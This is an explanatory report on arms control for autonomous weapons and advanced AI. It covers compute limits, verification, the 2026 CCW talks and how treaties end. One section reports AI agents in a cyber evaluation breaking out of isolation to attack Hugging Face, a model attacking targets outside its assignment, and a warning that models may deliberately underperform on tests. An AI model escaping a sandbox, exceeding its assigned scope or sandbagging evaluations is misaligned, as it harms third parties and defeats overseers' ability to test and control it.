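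AI chips differ from uranium in more important ways. Physics largely determines how much uranium a bomb needs, and the IAEA's benchmark is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form, but the compute needed for a given AI capability falls every year. Most civilian reactors use uranium enriched to less than 5%, far below the roughly 90% usual for weapons, whereas a useful commercial model and a dangerous one may need the same chips and the same number of operations. AI chips are widely used and hard to distinguish by purpose, and limits are hardest to verify when a technology has both traits.

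Uranium leaves traces, but a chip may carry no trace of an illegal training run that ended a month ago. A state can also copy a model it trained in secret, whereas it can use a hidden kilogram of uranium in only one bomb.

Fujimoto and Benz add that governments led the development of nuclear weapons while private companies lead in AI, and that AI may change substantially during a negotiation. Even nuclear inspectors have trouble finding small hidden plants. Iran kept the construction of its underground enrichment site at Fordow secret until 2009. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies, and an AI inspectorate would probably depend on them even more.

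### Objections to a ban

Defining a limit would be difficult even if people agreed on the meaning of "superintelligence". A compute limit can be measured, but it would cover a harmless large model and miss a dangerous small one. Daley points out that models can also gain new abilities by using more compute during inference, without a new training run. A compute threshold is therefore better suited to deciding which projects must be declared and inspected than to deciding which are dangerous.

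A ban would also disrupt civilian work, which the ban on blinding lasers did not. Companies use the same chips for research and commercial services, and a limit of 10^24 FLOP would prevent them from training replacements for models already in use. Supporters can reply that existing models would remain available and that the disruption is small compared with human extinction. That argument will persuade governments only if they believe that the danger is real and that their rivals would stop too.

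Enforcement has to be fast, because a state that finishes training can copy the model. With about 480,000 chips, a government could complete the example training run in 30 days, only six days longer than the Iran nuclear deal allowed for settling a single dispute over access. Baker and colleagues list possible responses to a violation, from sanctions to cyber or military attacks. Fujimoto and Benz describe a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states would sabotage any rival that tried to dominate AI. Sabotage might stop a training run, but it could also start a conflict of the kind arms control is meant to prevent.

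A ban could also concentrate power. If only one international laboratory may train the most advanced models, whoever controls it has an advantage. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include "kill-switches" for chips, which could let whoever controls them disable another country's computers. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown, or letting inspectors see licence requests without being able to refuse them. They also limit their scheme to very large computing projects, which protects small users at first, but less so if states have to keep lowering the size threshold.

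### Abilities that nobody ordered

A definition by purpose would not cover dangerous capabilities that an AI developer did not intend. A developer may train a general model for a lawful purpose, such as writing and repairing software, and find that it can also break into computers. A chemist who makes nerve agent, by contrast, usually knows what it is for.

Cyber evaluations in 2026 illustrated the problem. OpenAI first treated a new model as "High" risk in cybersecurity in February. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it rated GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, "Critical". Britain's AI Security Institute tested an early version with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) reports that the model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs by compromising software they relied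 on, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model had been asked to carry out these attacks, all of which were simulated.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cyber evaluation broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The evaluation group METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had taken part. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

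These cases show that a model intended as a commercial product can acquire the abilities of a cyber weapon and use them without being instructed to. The abilities did not necessarily appear by accident, since developers want models that are good at finding flaws in software.

Negotiators could ban dangerous capabilities directly, but a model has to be trained before anyone can test it for them. Baker and colleagues suggest testing at regular intervals during training, so that inspectors could stop a run partway through. The tests are still unreliable. Scher and Thiergart warn that evaluators may fail to bring out everything a model can do, and that developers or the model itself may deliberately make it perform badly. A model can also pass the tests and then gain a banned capability in post-training.

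### How far governments and companies have gone

Existing rules rely on what developers report. The EU AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, while the United States revoked its order requiring developers to report in January 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that none of the EU, the United States and Britain has set up an independent technical way to check the compute figures that developers report.

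Export controls on chips may provide some practice in verifying limits on AI. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes remote video inspections of data centres as "relatively established" and suggests using export checks to test methods for a later AI agreement. Export checks would verify the location of chips sold abroad, but not of chips a country makes for itself.

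After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Axios reported the agreement in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). An incident channel could reduce misunderstandings, but it is much less than an agreement to limit training or admit inspectors.

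In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators. ANI reported that month that Sam Altman had pledged the same for OpenAI. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls and external auditors. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police".

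Evaluators inside a company could notice a dangerous model before its release and gain experience that treaty inspectors would need. But they would be there by the company's consent, whereas the American inspectors at the Votkinsk missile factory had a treaty right to stay. The evaluators would also be unable to find chips elsewhere.

Daley considers a more modest agreement, in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let a joint body monitor them, without capping what either could build. Each would get some warning of the other's progress. Even this agreement would be hard to negotiate, because the records could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how quickly a country can assemble computing power. A government that expected a lead in AI to give it a lasting advantage would also have little reason to sign.

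## Getting a ban adopted and keeping it in force

A forum's rules largely determine who can block a ban negotiated there. The CCW decides by consensus, so one government can block a text that all the others want. Where states can vote, a majority can finish a treaty, but the outvoted governments will probably not join. Diplomats have spent thirteen years seeking consensus on autonomous weapons. A group of states gave up on addressing cluster munitions through the CCW and completed a separate treaty in fifteen months.

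### Thirteen years in Geneva

In 2013 the CCW's parties asked their chairperson to hold an informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons. Three meetings followed, in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Later in 2016, the Fifth Review Conference set up a formal expert group.

By the Sixth Review Conference, in December 2021, Austria, Chile, Ireland, New Zealand and many others wanted to start negotiating binding rules. The Japan Times' *Japan and U.S. block advancement in U.N. talks on autonomous weapons* (2021) lists the opponents as Japan, the United States, Australia, South Korea, India, Russia and Israel. The opponents expected these weapons to react faster than people and keep soldiers out of danger. China said it did not oppose binding measures, provided states first agreed on definitions. The conference told the experts to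 "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022).

The following year the experts could not agree on a stronger mandate, so they renewed the existing one. They also could not agree on how long to meet in 2023, with Russia insisting on ten days and many others wanting twenty, as Reaching Critical Will reported. In November 2023 the parties gave the experts a more definite task, to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging its nature. This mandate led to the text of September 2026, which defines an autonomous weapon broadly.

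Support for a treaty grew in the meantime. In November 2025 Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland submitted a working paper on behalf of 44 delegations, including France, Germany and Pakistan (United Nations, 2025). By August 2026 the campaign Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states that had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. Its count of states in favour of a binding instrument reached 98 during the November conference.

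On 29 October 2026 the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's committee on disarmament, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution calling for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, while China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those that abstained, according to *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*, an AFP report in The Straits Times. Governments give up almost nothing by voting for such a resolution, so the 98 states are a better guide than the 163 to how many might join a treaty.

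### What Russia and the United States opposed

Russia and the United States are both developing autonomous weapons and do not want a treaty to limit them. Opponents of new rules also argue that the existing law of war is adequate. The duty to spare civilians does apply whatever weapon an army uses, but existing law has no rule on how much of an attack a person must decide.

The United States offered a five-year process towards a non-binding instrument, whereas Russia objected to any negotiations. In an earlier round, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures*, both had resisted even listing human control as a subject for discussion.

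The main proposals before the Seventh Review Conference differed in pace and legal force. Magnus Løvold, who reports on the talks for Lex International, a group that favours a treaty, described the two most detailed proposals, one in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026) and the other in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026).

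| Proposal | Timetable | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | 25 days of negotiation in 2027 | A draft protocol that year |
| Elmer Schialer of Peru, chair-designate of the relevant committee | 15 days in 2027 and 15 in 2028 | A draft protocol by 2028 |
| United States | Five years | A non-binding instrument |
| What the conference adopted | Two years, 2027 and 2028 | "An instrument", legal status undecided |

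### The conference of November 2026

The conference opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November and stalled before noon. Russia objected to letting observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, take part in the debate, and the conference could not adopt an agenda without consensus. Campaigners suspected that Moscow wanted to avoid criticism of its alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine. Delegates then did much of their bargaining in private, and they never formally reviewed the convention, which is the purpose of such conferences.

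A clear majority initially backed Schialer's plan for a binding protocol by 2028. The account in Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, shows how the delegates weakened it:

- By Thursday evening they had put all the operative parts in square brackets, which mark wording in dispute. One suggestion was to replace "negotiate" with "consider and formulate".
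- On Friday they discussed a "framework protocol" that would mostly specify and codify existing law. Hardly anyone knew what a framework protocol was.
- At about two on Saturday morning the text proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". It no longer promised a binding treaty.
- Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three the text had "elaborate" instead, and the phrase about prohibitions had gone.

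Løvold wants a treaty, so his judgement of the result is predictable, but the Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, confirmed part of his account by telling reporters that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Løvold's details implicate Russia more than the United States, although he blames both in his headline. Russia's objection also casts doubt on the argument that existing law is enough. A government that really held this view could have accepted talks on codifying that law, unless it feared that codification would lead to new rules.

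The expert group will work through 2027 and 2028, then recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding agreement was "still open". António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Anews reported that the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

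The mandate excludes nothing, as Nakamitsu says, but Russia and the United States keep their vetoes in 2028. The experts already had a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus" in 2021, and it produced no treaty. The new mandate at least refers to an instrument rather than "possible measures". Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy, according to *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times. In *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), the Future of Life Institute called for taking the issue elsewhere, and Stop Killer Robots had already named the General Assembly as a possible forum.

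### Taking the talks elsewhere

States have bypassed a consensus forum before. In 1996 India blocked the nuclear test ban in the Conference on Disarmament, so Australia took the finished text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty, which the Assembly then adopted by 154 votes to 3. The United States voted in favour both times, and supporters had only a few opponents to bypass, whereas the opponents of a treaty on autonomous weapons include two of the states whose participation would matter most.

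Cluster munitions are therefore a closer comparison. A cluster munition scatters many small bombs, and those that don't explode on landing can kill people later. After Israel used them heavily in Lebanon in 2006, the CCW's review conference that November failed to agree on a mandate for a treaty. Norway then invited interested governments to Oslo, where 46 states promised in February 2007 to finish a treaty by the end of 2008.

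The Oslo process differed from the CCW in several ways. Governments joined by accepting its aim, so those that opposed a ban mostly stayed away. The participating governments set their own deadline, and campaigners and survivors took part openly. At the final conference, in Dublin in May 2008, the rules allowed a two-thirds vote if delegates could not reach general agreement. They never had to vote, probably in part because everyone knew that a lone objector would lose.

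In Dublin, 107 states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions. To win over countries with stockpiles, they excluded weapons with fewer than ten heavy submunitions, provided that each submunition can detect and attack a single target and has electronic safeguards to keep it from remaining live on the ground. They also let parties fight alongside allies that still use cluster munitions, which mattered to NATO members. The treaty had 111 parties after its first withdrawal, in March 2025.

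A consensus rule can also protect a strong treaty from a weak one. In 2011 the United States, Russia, China and others supported a CCW protocol that would have prohibited only cluster munitions made before 1980. About 50 states blocked it because it would have given legal approval to newer munitions.

### Whether a treaty restrains those who stay out

The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel never joined the cluster munitions convention. Neither did Brazil, one of the seven sponsors of negotiations on autonomous weapons in 2026.

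Supporters of the Convention on Cluster Munitions argue that it restrained even states that had not joined, by making the weapon disreputable. The United States has hardly used cluster munitions since 2009, and the last US manufacturer stopped making them in 2016, citing falling orders and the political climate. The parties to the convention destroyed all their declared stocks, about 1.5 million munitions containing 179 million submunitions.

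Russia has used cluster munitions extensively in Ukraine since 2022, and Ukraine has used them too. In July 2023 the United States began sending Ukraine American cluster munitions because ordinary artillery shells were running short. The Pentagon had already dropped a plan to retire its less reliable types of cluster munition. The stigma against these weapons seems to have influenced governments that had little need for them, but to have failed once a large war created the need.

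The convention still achieved a good deal, because Britain, France and Germany gave up weapons they owned. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the main developers might achieve less. Some of its parties would be promising not to deploy weapons they did not have, and this would not slow development in Russia or the United States. The parties could refuse to sell parts or share military data, but that would affect a drone maker more than a team writing targeting software.

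A treaty without the leading states is therefore worth having if it is meant to protect civilians from the armies of states that do join, or to build a norm over decades. It is a poor substitute for agreement between the leading powers if the aim is to stop an arms race between them. A treaty limiting compute for advanced AI systems would leave a large part of the problem unaddressed if either the United States or China stayed out.

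### How agreements end

The INF Treaty ended in a dispute over whether one missile was legal. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a forbidden range, and later identified it as the 9M729. Russia replied that the missile could fly only 480 kilometres, 20 short of the banned range, and accused the United States of its own violations, including launchers in Romania that Russia said could fire cruise missiles.

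American intelligence said in November 2018 that Russia had first tested the missile over a long distance from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles not meant for use on land. Russia had then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher over less than 500 kilometres. Each flight could look legal by itself, and only somebody who knew that both involved the same missile could see the violation.

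Inspectors could not settle the argument because the treaty's inspections had ended in 2001. In January 2019 Russia displayed the missile's canister to foreign officers and journalists, but American and allied officials stayed away, and the canister's appearance could not establish the missile's range. The United States had another motive for leaving, because China was free to build such missiles and had many. It gave notice in February 2019, and the treaty ended six months later. Withdrawing in response to the alleged violation freed Russia to deploy the missile openly. In the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar, by contrast, the United States had stayed in the ABM Treaty and eventually got the radar dismantled.

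New START took effect in February 2011 for an initial term of ten years, with one extension of up to five, which the United States and Russia used in 2021. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, citing American support for Ukraine, but said it would respect the numerical limits. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to observe those limits for another year, but no formal agreement followed and the treaty expired on schedule in February 2026.

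Other states left because they felt less safe. Lithuania withdrew from the cluster munitions convention in March 2025, although it reportedly had no cluster munitions. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Mine Ban Treaty that December, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five border Russia, which never joined the treaty.

Ukraine could not leave as easily, because withdrawal from the Mine Ban Treaty takes effect after six months, and a state that is then at war remains bound until the war ends. In July 2025 Ukraine announced it was suspending its obligations instead, and several other parties objected that the treaty does not allow this. The wartime rule keeps a government from abandoning a ban just when it most wants the weapon, but it may also lead governments that fear war to leave while they are still at peace.

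### How quickly a state can rearm after leaving

Three withdrawals suggest that how fast a state rearms depends less on whether it once owned the weapon than on other factors.

| Withdrawal | What the state had when it left | Time until it was armed again, or for the first time |
|---|---|---|
| United States from the INF Treaty, August 2019 | No land-based missiles since 1991, but a similar missile on ships | 16 days to a test; about 40 months to the first battery |
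| United States from the ABM Treaty, June 2002 | No working defence against long-range missiles, but years of permitted testing | About 25 months to the first interceptor in its silo |
| North Korea from the NPT, announced January 2003 | No tested bomb, but a reactor and spent fuel containing plutonium | About 45 months to the first nuclear test |

The American missile defence was new, yet it arrived sooner than the replacement for a missile the United States had once owned. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, and they differed in funding and urgency. But in each, the state had been free to keep something close to the weapon, such as the sea-based version, a test programme or a civilian reactor. A ban gives lasting protection if it covers the slowest part of building the weapon, whether or not anyone has built it before.

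The length of notice matters more when rearming is fast. Let N be the notice period, R the time needed to build and field the weapon, and P the part of that work which a state may lawfully do before it leaves. If it obeys the treaty until the end, other states have this much warning:

N + (R − P)

If a missile takes 36 months to field, including 12 months of permitted research, and the notice period is six months, other states have 30 months of warning. But if an autonomous mode takes two months to write and test, and the treaty allows all of this work in simulation, R − P is zero and the only warning is the notice period.

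Most arms agreements require only short notice of withdrawal. The NPT and the Biological Weapons Convention require three months, and the ABM and INF treaties required six. The CCW requires a year, and under both it and the Mine Ban Treaty, a state at war remains bound until the fighting ends. A year is a sensible minimum for a ban on software, since rivals may need that long to adapt their defences. But a notice period helps only if a government withdraws openly, and one planning a surprise attack would not give notice.

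### Keeping the text up to date

Most arms treaties provide for regular review. The United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016) records that the CCW's parties agreed at their first review conference to consider holding one every five years. These meetings can add rules that governments already want, but the 2026 conference shows that one state can prevent even the review.

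States can change a treaty's technical annexes faster than its main text. Amending the main text of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires a special conference at which no state votes against the amendment, followed by ratifications. A change to the lists of chemicals is approved if the OPCW's executive council recommends it and no state objects within 90 days. If a state objects, the annual conference decides, by a two-thirds vote if necessary.

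Even under this quicker procedure, the listing of the Novichok nerve agents took effect only in June 2020, 27 months after the Salisbury attack. The delay was tolerable because the convention already banned them as weapons. A similar delay would be far more serious for a limit on training compute. If efficiency improved threefold a year, developers would need only about a twelfth as many operations to train a forbidden model by the time states had lowered the limit.

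Negotiators could avoid this by writing the reductions into the treaty, so that the limit falls every year unless the parties vote to stop it. They could also borrow from the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, whose parties can tighten existing controls by a two-thirds vote that binds all of them without new ratifications. Governments may be less willing to accept this for weapons, but they could restrict such votes to changing a single number in the treaty.

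An expiry date makes a ban easier to sign because a government knows that it can reconsider. But the ban may then come up for renewal just as the weapon becomes attractive, as the five-year term of the 1899 balloon declaration shows. The parties to the NPT handled this better by giving the treaty an initial term of 25 years and agreeing that a majority would then decide how long to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely. Under New START, by contrast, either side could let the limits lapse by doing nothing. A preventive ban is safer if it continues by default and ending it requires a decision.

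Governments can also check their own weapons. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires each party to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law, starting when it is studying or developing the weapon. The United States has not joined the protocol but carries out similar reviews. A government lawyer can see classified designs and source code that a foreign inspector would not, and can object before an army has spent much money.

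National reviews are weak because the government judges itself, usually in secret. Few states are known to have a regular procedure. Software makes review harder, because lawyers may approve a drone in January and the army may retrain its targeting model in March. A useful rule would require a new review whenever an update changed which targets the weapon could select or what a person had to approve. States could also share their review procedures without revealing the weapons.

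### Answering a suspected violation

A government that suspects cheating usually begins by asking questions. The INF Treaty had a special commission for this, which discussed the disputed Russian missile in 2016 and 2017 without result. Such talks work best for resolving honest mistakes and clarifying ambiguous rules, because a state cheating deliberately has no reason to answer truthfully.

The next step under many treaties is a complaint to the UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can veto any action. In 2022 Russia complained to the Council that the United States was supporting biological weapons work in Ukraine and asked for an investigation. Only Russia and China voted in favour, while the United States, Britain and France voted against and the other ten members abstained. Complaints are of little use against a permanent member or a state it protects, and governments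 can also use them for propaganda.

In November 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of a UN team that had been identifying who used chemical weapons in Syria. The Chemical Weapons Convention's parties got around the veto in June 2018 by voting 82 to 24 to let the OPCW identify those responsible itself. After its investigators blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks, the parties suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021. The suspension was a mild punishment for the use of nerve gas, but the investigation put an authoritative finding on the record despite Russian opposition.

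Drafters can also write the voting rules so that states protecting an accused country must win a vote to stop a response. A challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote against it within 12 hours. The Iran nuclear deal treated sanctions similarly. If a party to the deal complained of serious non-performance, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in late September.

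Both devices have limits. No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection under the convention. Russia and China reduced the pressure on Iran by refusing to recognise the return of sanctions. An automatic response also needs a clear trigger, such as a missing launch record or a refusal to hand one over. States would argue over a trigger like "too little human judgement".

Responding in time is even harder for software, because the accused state may deploy the forbidden capability before anyone finishes investigating. Negotiators could therefore agree on early steps that require no finding of guilt, such as halting the use of one type of drone while inspectors examine its records. A short halt does little harm to an innocent state in peacetime but could make it lose a battle in war, so the parties would have to decide beforehand whether the halt applied in wartime.
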